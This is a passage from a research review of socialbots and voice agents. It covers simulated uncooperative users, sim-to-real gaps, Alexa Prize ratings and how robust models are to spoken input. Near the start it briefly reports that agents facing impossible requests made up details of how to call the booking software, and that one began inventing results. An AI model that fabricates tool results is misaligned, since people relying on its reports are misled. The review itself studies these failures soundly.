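| Chatting about other things, and complaining if ignored | 29.1% | 89.3% |
| Sending very short or unfinished messages | 17.7% | 88.2% |
| Asking for services the agent can't provide | 12.3% | 89.3% |
| Getting impatient, with abuse and threats | 10.6% | 90.7% |

The agents failed even though the simulated user eventually gave them every necessary detail. A program checked for this, and the researchers reran any conversation in which details were missing.

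The agents failed in different ways:

- When users chatted about other things, weaker agents ignored them and drew complaints. They often reached the limit of 30 reasoning steps before they had finished the task.
- When users grew angry, every model apologised much more often. The apologies used up steps and could make the user angrier still.
- When messages were short or unfinished, agents made up details of how to call the booking software.
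- When users asked for the impossible, some agents kept rereading the software's instructions, and one began to invent results.

Of the four kinds of user behavior, casual chat reduced task completion the most. Socialbots are built for casual chat, so these percentages can't predict how one would do with uncooperative users. Abuse, the subject of much socialbot research, reduced task completion the least, but the test didn't measure how well the agent responded to it.

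Difficult behaviours did more harm in combination. When users both strayed from the subject and sent unfinished messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success on the booking tasks fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. A simpler simulator, which was just instructed to behave in these ways, lowered it only to 87.6%. A developer who used the simpler one would conclude that the agent was fairly robust. Nine annotators preferred the more elaborate simulator in about 70% of comparisons, but these comparisons did not include real customers.

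Simulated users can also supply training examples. Shim and colleagues first trained a small language model only on successful booking conversations with cooperative users. It succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users, but only 61.2% with those who asked for unavailable services and 73.0% with those who sent incomplete messages. After training on a mixture that included all four difficult behaviours, its success rates with those two groups rose to 85.7% and 78.4%. Its average over all five kinds of user rose from 78.8% to 86.9%, and it did no worse with the cooperative ones.

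A simulator can therefore supply examples that a corpus lacks, if its designer has thought of them. However, the same simulator produced both the training and test users in this experiment, so part of the gain may not carry over to human users.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly measured the difference between simulated and real users. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks for the same fictional airline and shop, then had 31 language models play the customer in those tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

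Their similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four concern behaviour: how the user writes, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these combines several measurements, and a measurement of M for the simulator and H for people gives

agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's turns were short, compared with 1% of turns from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. This gives 100 × 2 × 1/30, or about 7. 15.3% of people's turns were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's, which gives about 48.

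The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, after sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings each kind of user gave the agent afterwards. The researchers also collected three separate batches of human conversations for every task and compared them with one another to find out how alike people are.

| Part of the index | Between people | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator |
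|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Handling uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Writing style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. Because every part of the index counts equally, a simulator can lose many points for using too many polite phrases, even if the phrases hardly affect the agent. The index is therefore a rough guide to whether a simulator will give misleading test results.

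The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' cooperativeness. A simulator often gives a full name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, people may write "This is ridiculous", while simulators tend to politely suggest trying something else.

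This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the simulators' cooperativeness while keeping everything else the same. Shim and colleagues did this with different agents, and success usually fell when the simulated users became less cooperative.

Simulators also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for instance, rated it as more human-like by 55% of the length of the scale. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's own check, which compares the final database with the expected one. They said that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. A developer who relies on either measure may therefore misjudge what customers would think of the agent.

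The researchers told one simulator, based on GPT-5-mini, to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its behaviour became more human, but other behaviour became less human, which lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people.

These results have two limits when applied to socialbots. Both studies tested text-based agents with a definite task, so none of the users' words went through a speech recogniser, and no one had come just to talk. The human customers were also crowdworkers playing a role, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They may have been more patient than someone whose flight had really been cancelled. If so, the simulators differ from the public even more than the index shows.

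### Simulators trained on real users' turns

A developer can train a language model to predict what users write next instead of telling it to act like a user. The model learns to imitate the user's turns, with the bot's turns as context, which is the reverse of how a bot is usually trained. Traits such as vagueness and impatience make users poor examples for a bot, but they are useful for training a simulated user.

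Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a simulator in this way on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. They then used it to train a small assistant. The assistant and the simulator took up to five turns each, two other language models scored the conversation, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way, but with a simulator that only had instructions to act as a user.

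In one study, 283 people compared pairs of assistants. The assistant trained with the instructed simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It also won 57.3% of comparisons with the other trained assistant.

More elaborate instructions helped, but less than using the WildChat simulator. In an automatic test on real users' requests, an assistant trained with the basic instructed simulator beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Giving the simulator a persona, such as an impatient user, raised this to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 68.4% of the time, and 75.0% with a larger version of that simulator. Making the instructed simulator larger did not clearly improve the results.

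These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose comparison included four models specially trained to imitate users or seem human. These four models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, whose training method Suh and colleagues followed, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

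The simulators in the two studies had different tasks. A customer-service simulator has to follow a detailed brief, with the right order number and constraints, and small models trained to imitate users seem to be bad at this. The WildChat simulator needed only a general aim, such as having a text rewritten more concisely. The assistant trained with it improved most on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and showed no clear advantage over its rival on mathematics or programming. Socialbot conversations are more like the open-ended tasks, so this approach may suit socialbots better than its low index scores suggest.

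But a simulator can only imitate the users in its training data. WildChat's users typed to an assistant, mostly to get something done. Suh and colleagues did not test how their assistants responded to abuse. A simulator for spoken socialbots would need transcripts of people talking to one. The Alexa Prize produced many, but researchers outside the competition had no access to them, as Shuster and colleagues pointed out in the LIGHT study.

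## 2023 to 2026: large language models given spoken input

The university teams in the Alexa Prize had transcripts of people talking to socialbots, and by 2023 they also had much larger language models. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* that all nine teams in the fifth competition built such models into their bots. Vicuna, an open model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, was a popular choice, and Amazon supplied its own model with 20 billion. By comparison, the model that wrote Chirpy Cardinal's everyday talk in 2020 had 345 million parameters.

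The larger models replaced much of the hand-written dialogue that earlier competitive bots relied on. Some teams wrote few scripts or none. One of them, GauchoChat from UC Santa Barbara, used Vicuna for most of its replies. It won first place and $250,000, according to UCSB's *GauchoChat team wins overall first-place for the Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge*.

Developers had trained these models to respond to requests, so the models seldom introduced a subject. This is a handicap with users who say only a few words at a time. The GauchoChat team therefore wrote 20 instructions for the model, telling it, for example, to offer sympathy or share a personal fact, and trained a small network on users' ratings to choose among them. Telling a bot to share personal facts also risks the false claims that had bothered Viola's users. The bot's average rating rose by about 0.5 after this change,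 and by 0.3 to 0.4 after the team added a component that changed the subject when a user seemed to be losing interest. As with Viola, these figures compare different periods, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

Larger models also took longer to reply, and Johnston and colleagues call delay a critical factor in users' ratings. Teams ran components in parallel, prepared likely replies in advance and had the bot say something brief while it generated the rest. They often used a smaller model because it was faster and cheaper.

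### Why the ratings can't show whether socialbots improved

Just before the finals, the highest seven-day average rating was 3.50. Gabriel and colleagues had reported 3.71 at the same stage of the third competition. The people giving the ratings had also changed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that large language models made socialbots worse. By 2023, many raters had heard of or tried text chatbots based on large language models. Johnston and colleagues think this raised their expectations, though they didn't measure expectations directly.

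Amazon had also changed the conversations and how it collected ratings. For the first time, bots could show pictures and text on devices with screens. Conversations on those devices had a top rating of 3.54, and the longest tenth lasted at least 14 minutes 27 seconds, compared with 9 minutes 8 seconds for all devices. After the semifinals, people could rate a bot by touching the screen. The share of conversations longer than 30 seconds that received a rating then rose from 45% to 55%, so the averages included people who would previously have left without rating.

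A fairer method is to have the same people rate both bots. Amazon did this within the 2023 competition by taking only the users who had rated both bots in a pair and counting how many rated each one higher. If bots A and B are equally good, about half of the users who rate them differently should prefer A. The chance that 60 or more out of 100 such users would prefer A is then only about 3%. Amazon would have had to put the 2020 bots back online to compare them with the 2023 bots this way.

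No team reached the competition's goal of a 4.0 score and 20 minutes of engaging conversation, according to Amazon Science's *SocialBot Grand Challenge 2022*.

Amazon then turned to competitions about programming. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Call for Applications* advertised a 2024 challenge on the security of language models that write code. In the version described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five university teams built safe programming assistants and five built bots to attack them. ACL's *Call for Proposals* invited teams to a second year, on software agents, with finals in September 2026. The Czech Technical University (CTU), whose Alquist team had entered every socialbot competition, treats the Nova challenge as the same competition under a new name, saying that the Amazon competition was "then still" called the socialbot challenge (CTU, 2025).

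Each rating covers a whole conversation, so even a fair comparison of ratings between years would not show whether larger models handled speech better. Testing this requires giving a model the same request in typed and spoken form.

### The same questions, typed and spoken

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared speech-like and typed input to five open language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used six standard tests: three of school arithmetic, one of programming and two multiple-choice. They took 200 questions from each test, or 164 for programming, and altered the wording in 17 ways, a set they call HIVE. Eleven of the alterations imitate speech or the effects of transcription software, and six imitate typing errors.

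In one original question, Miguel uses two pads of paper a week, with 30 sheets in each, and the task is to work out how many sheets he uses every month. The conversational version begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". Another version imitates a prepared talk, with few hesitations. A third imitates the output of a dictation tool that condenses speech into one neat sentence, with the question moved to the front.

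For each test, Hu and colleagues divided the models' accuracy on the altered questions by their accuracy on the originals. They combined the six ratios by taking their geometric mean:

relative change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆)^(1/6) − 1

The −7.4% for conversational transcripts corresponds to a loss of about 4.6 percentage points.

| Alteration | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational transcript | −7.4% |
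| Conversational transcript with the fillers removed | −7.6% |
| Conversational transcript tightened by a language model, clauses in the same order | −7.0% or −8.1%, depending on the model |
| Conversational transcript compressed and reordered | −24.1% |
| Prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Written question with fillers added | −4.4% |
| Written question without capitals or punctuation | −2.7% |
| Written question with numbers as words | −2.0% |
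| Written question with up to three words replaced by ones that sound alike | −0.4% |
| Typing errors (average of six kinds) | −3.0% |

Bad rewriting caused part of the loss measured for compressed questions. A language model checked whether each altered question still asked the same thing, and rejected 27% of the compressed ones. On the rest, the loss was 14.9%. The loss for conversational transcripts barely changed, at 7.0%. The same model had done most of the rewriting, so it may have failed to detect some of its own mistakes. The researchers read 20 conversational questions that had passed the check but that one model had answered wrongly, and found that three had changed in meaning.

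In a separate test, accuracy stayed level until about 12% of the words contained a typing error, then fell. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, because a word with three errors is often unrecognizable.

On arithmetic and programming, where the model had to compose an answer, the spoken versions lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did. On multiple-choice questions there was no clear difference, perhaps because the options help a model work out what the question means. A socialbot also composes its replies, but few replies to small talk depend on every detail of a sentence the way an arithmetic answer does.

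The researchers also considered whether the models had memorised the well-known arithmetic questions and failed to recognise them when reworded. On a newly written set of similar questions, the spoken versions still lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 on the well-known set, so memorisation can explain only a small part of the loss.

### Why removing the fillers did not help

Adding fillers such as "um" to written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting them from conversational transcripts did not improve it. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

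Deleting the fillers shortened the conversational questions but left them as chains of clauses. Conversational questions had 18 commas and fewer than one full stop on average, while written ones had about two of each.

In the 20 failures that the researchers read, the model made no arithmetic mistakes. It had mostly solved the wrong problem. One question said that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and asked how many more plays were left in two DVDs that people had played 356 and 135 times. From the written question, the model correctly worked out

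(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

In the conversational version, the limit of 1,000 came in the middle of a long sentence, and the model applied it to both DVDs together:

1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

In 11 of the 20 failures, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In another five, it lost track of the final question and gave some other quantity.

Hu and colleagues propose a more general explanation based on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model takes as input. For each alteration, they measured

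token survival = original tokens still present / all tokens in the original question

Compression kept only 52% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while replacing words with others that sound alike kept 99% and lowered it by 0.3 points. Across 18 kinds of alteration, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of original tokens kept, but only −0.28 with the number of new tokens. This would explain why deleting fillers fails, since it removes what the speaker added but does not restore the original wording that was lost.

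This is a useful rule of thumb, but it treats all tokens as equally important, just as WER does with words. Changing "2 pads" to "3 pads" would destroy one token and make the answer wrong. Dropping half the articles and prepositions destroyed about 6% of the tokens and did no measurable harm. Adding fillers lowered accuracy even though it left 95% of the tokens in place. The DVD example suggests that the arrangement of the clauses matters as well as the number of original words that remain.

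Developers of voice systems should be wary of software that rewrites what users say. Restoring punctuation is much safer because it keeps all of the user's words. Amazon gave the 2023 teams a component that rewrote users' turns to fill in what they had left unsaid, such as what "it" referred to. Unlike compression, which removes information, this kind of rewriting adds it and may well help, but developers should test the bot's replies with and without it.

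### Retraining and extra reasoning

Hu and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, less sensitive to spoken wording. They collected its correct answers to written questions and trained it to give the same answers to the spoken versions. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left the original network unchanged.

The gap between written and conversational questions closed only when the model got worse at written ones. Before retraining, it answered 60.9% of written questions and 57.2% of conversational ones correctly. The strongest retraining changed these figures to 58.0% and 58.3%. A gentler version kept accuracy on written questions at 60.3% but didn't improve it on conversational ones, where it was 56.5%. Even for a device that people only talk to, the stronger version may not be worthwhile, because it gained just 1.1 points on conversational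 questions and lowered accuracy on prepared talk from 60.2% to 58.3%. Amazon's researchers had found in 2020 that training on simulated recognition errors did little for real recordings. Neither result rules out gains from training a model on a large amount of real speech from the start.

Extra reasoning helped more with typed questions than with spoken ones. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 164 arithmetic questions with this feature off and on.

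| Alteration | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | None |
| Letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversational transcript | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed transcript | 27.0 | 33.5 |

With so few questions, the improvement for conversational transcripts amounts to one or two answers. Hu and colleagues say that reasoning helps when the original tokens are still there, but this doesn't fit their results well, because replacing a letter also breaks up a token, and reasoning repaired that damage completely. A simpler explanation is that a misspelling is easy to notice and undo, whereas a fluent sentence that has lost a detail gives no sign that anything is missing.

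Reasoning still made the model better at spoken questions overall, because it raised accuracy on the written originals from 78.7% to 88.4%. Subtracting the losses in the table gives 82.9% for conversational transcripts with reasoning, which is above the 78.7% for written questions without it. A more capable model can therefore be an improvement for people who speak to it, even if it works better for people who type.

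The study's main limitation is that it contains no audio. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote the spoken versions, so they have no recognition errors like "a tongue off money". The researchers had built a version in which a synthetic voice reads the questions to a speech recogniser, but left it out partly because a recogniser transcribes such clear speech almost perfectly. They also warn against using the size of these losses as an estimate for commercial voice assistants, which use far stronger models.

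### A recogniser with GPT-4o, and models that take audio directly

*VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech language models on spoken trivia questions, along with a cascade in which OpenAI's Whisper recogniser passed a transcript to GPT-4o. The researchers had synthetic voices read 2,300 questions and then disrupted the recordings in nine ways. In some, the speaker stuttered, paused or asked about the capital of Italy before correcting the country to France, while others had background noise.

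Each score is a system's accuracy on the disrupted recordings divided by its accuracy on the fluent ones, so a score of 1 means the disruption did not reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-audio is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that takes audio directly.

| Disruption | Whisper and GPT-4o | GPT-4o-audio | Average of the 22 speech language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sounds and words | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
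| Fillers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Pauses | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Asking the wrong question first | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant talk before the question | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| White noise | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Background music | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Other people talking | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

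Liu and colleagues conclude that speech language models lag behind both the cascade and people, who scored 0.97. The human score is only loosely comparable, because it comes from student raters who listened to a tenth of the recordings and judged whether the meaning was clear, which is easier than answering the questions correctly.

The comparison with the cascade mostly reflects which models the researchers chose. Many of the speech language models were small, and the seven with language models of 3 billion parameters or fewer averaged 0.75. Kimi-Audio, a better-trained open model, scored 0.98. GPT-4o-audio is the fairest match for a cascade built on GPT-4o, and the two systems answered almost the same share of fluent questions, 61.7% and 60.7%. On the eight disruptions other than white noise, GPT-4o-audio averaged 0.97 and the cascade averaged 0.95. GPT-4o-audio's score for white noise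 was 0.20, but that figure is doubtful because the study's more detailed results seem to give it for background music instead.

Irrelevant talk before the question also lowers the average for speech language models, which would be 0.87 without this disruption. Models scored either about 0.9 or more on it, or below 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models focus on the opening words and fail to switch to the question. But one of them, VocalNet-qwen25-7B, scored 0.99 when the disruption lasted 28 seconds and 0.22 when it lasted 45. Many of these models use Whisper's audio component, which processes sound in 30-second pieces, so they may never have received the question.

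A system can also score high while answering many questions wrong. Kimi-Audio answered only 45.5% of the fluent questions correctly, so its score of 0.98 corresponds to about 45% on disrupted ones. The cascade's lower score of 0.95 corresponds to about 58%.

The cascade handled stuttering worst. Its score barely fell when speakers repeated whole words, but it dropped to 0.69 when they repeated sounds inside words, as in "mount-ountain", compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o-audio. A recogniser has to write some word for every sound, and if it writes the wrong one, the language model has no access to what the person said. Liu and colleagues point out that people who have Parkinson's disease or have had a stroke may speak this way, so some users get much worse results than the average score.

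The choice of recogniser affected performance in noise more than the choice of language model did. When the researchers replaced Whisper with Wav2Vec, a weaker recogniser, the cascade's score for white noise dropped from 0.94 to 0.57. The score stayed at 0.94 when they replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The cascade's results fit Hu and colleagues' account, since most of these disruptions add words or sounds around the question and leave its wording intact. Adding fillers lowered the cascade's performance by 4%, about as much as it had lowered that of the much smaller models in the other study. But synthetic voices are easy to transcribe. Whisper's word error rate on the fluent recordings was under 5%, while a different recogniser's was 24.1% on Amazon's unscripted San Francisco conversations in 2021.

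### What direct audio recovers and what it confuses

In principle, a model that takes audio directly has an advantage over one that takes a transcript, because it could produce the transcript itself and also use whatever else the sound contains. In practice, models process audio imperfectly, and their language components have usually been trained on far more text than speech.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs with models of the same size. One system used Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes audio directly. The other passed Whisper's transcript to Qwen2.5, a text model. The researchers trained both on the same written examples of requests to home assistants, then tested them on recordings with background babble of three to seven other voices.

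They set the loudness of the babble by the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 5 decibels (dB), the speech is about three times as powerful as the babble, and at 0 dB they are equally powerful. The table shows the results for the models with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Clean speech, cascade | Clean speech, direct audio | 0 dB, cascade | 0 dB, direct audio |
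|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home commands, every detail right | 98.3% | 99.3% | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| More varied requests, purpose right | 82.0% | 86.0% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| The same varied requests, names and other details (F1) | 59.8% | 65.1% | 20.7% | 22.4% |
| Commands for the researchers' own product, every detail right | 89.7% | 90.2% | 44.8% | 55.3% |

Direct audio gave better results than the cascade in every row, and the margin was usually wider in heavy babble. The speech language model sometimes recovered a request that the transcript had lost. When Whisper transcribed "heat down" as "Feet down", the cascade tried to switch off "feet", while the speech language model turned down the heat. When someone asked whether it was going to rain on Monday, Whisper wrote "Is it going straight on Monday?" The cascade treated this as a question about transport, but the speech language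 model correctly treated it as one about the weather.

The speech language model's advantage over the cascade was less reliable for names and other exact details. With 3-billion-parameter models, the cascade was very slightly ahead on these once the babble reached 5 dB. In one example, a user asked for rap music and Whisper transcribed the request correctly. The cascade chose rap, while the speech language model recognized a request for a type of music but chose rock.

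Both systems handled purpose much better than details, even without noise. Given perfect transcripts, they scored 83% to 84% on details. With clean speech, those scores fell by 18 to 24 points, while scores for purpose fell by 6 to 9 points. Earlier socialbots had the same trouble with names.

Choi and colleagues tested only one family of small models and trained each model once. Their users were giving commands, which have a fairly small number of possible meanings. A model can guess that "feet down" must concern the heating because few other commands would make sense, but in open conversation the context narrows the possibilities less.

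### Choosing between the two designs

These results slightly favour direct audio when the language models are about equally capable, especially for stuttering and heavy background babble. But a cascade can use any text model, including one much better than the available speech language models, and that advantage may outweigh the information lost in transcription. Whisper with GPT-4o answered more disrupted trivia questions correctly than Kimi-Audio did, although Kimi-Audio lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

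A transcript also lets a developer find and correct errors, as the Alexa Prize teams did with confidence scores and lists of similar-sounding names. If a speech language model confuses rap with rock, there may be no intermediate text that shows the mistake. For a bot that often discusses particular people or films, a developer might therefore give the model both the audio and a transcript, though neither study tested this combination.

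Processing audio directly was also faster. Choi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter speech language model took an average of 0.88 seconds per request, compared with 1.11 seconds for the cascade. The saving of about a fifth matters in conversation, but the team measured it on research software that had not been tuned for speed.

A model that takes audio directly can also use a speaker's tone, which might have helped Sounding Board interpret "Yeah I did not" as no. Neither VOCALBENCH-DF nor the home-assistant study tested sarcasm or anger, so they can't show whether direct audio would help a socialbot handle a hostile user.

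### Knowing when the user has finished

In all of these tests, the model received a complete question. A live voice system first has to detect when the user has stopped talking, and Viola lost the ends of users' sentences when it ended their turns too soon.

If a device treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, it will interrupt anyone who pauses for 0.7 seconds to think of a name. Waiting a full second lets that person finish, but it delays every reply by another half second, on top of the time the language model needs.

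The pauses in VOCALBENCH-DF lasted up to 0.7 seconds in the main test, and GPT-4o-audio scored 0.99 on them. A model can therefore ignore a silence in the middle of a recording. A live device that stops listening after half a second of silence would have cut off some of those questions at the pause and sent the model only the first few words.

A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so it does not need such strict turns. If it starts too early, the user can keep talking and it can stop. But it has to distinguish a real interruption from a cough, a television or a listener's "uh-huh". If it stops for every sound, it will rarely finish a sentence, and if it ignores too many, it will talk over a user who is trying to end the conversation.

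A fair test of such a system therefore has to respond to the system's behavior, because a fixed recording can't stop when the bot interrupts or complain when the bot keeps talking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which Hu and colleagues cite among recent work on hesitant speech, tests whether full-duplex agents can use software tools when speakers hesitate and correct themselves. A socialbot test would also need people who have no task to finish, because they can leave when the timing becomes annoying.
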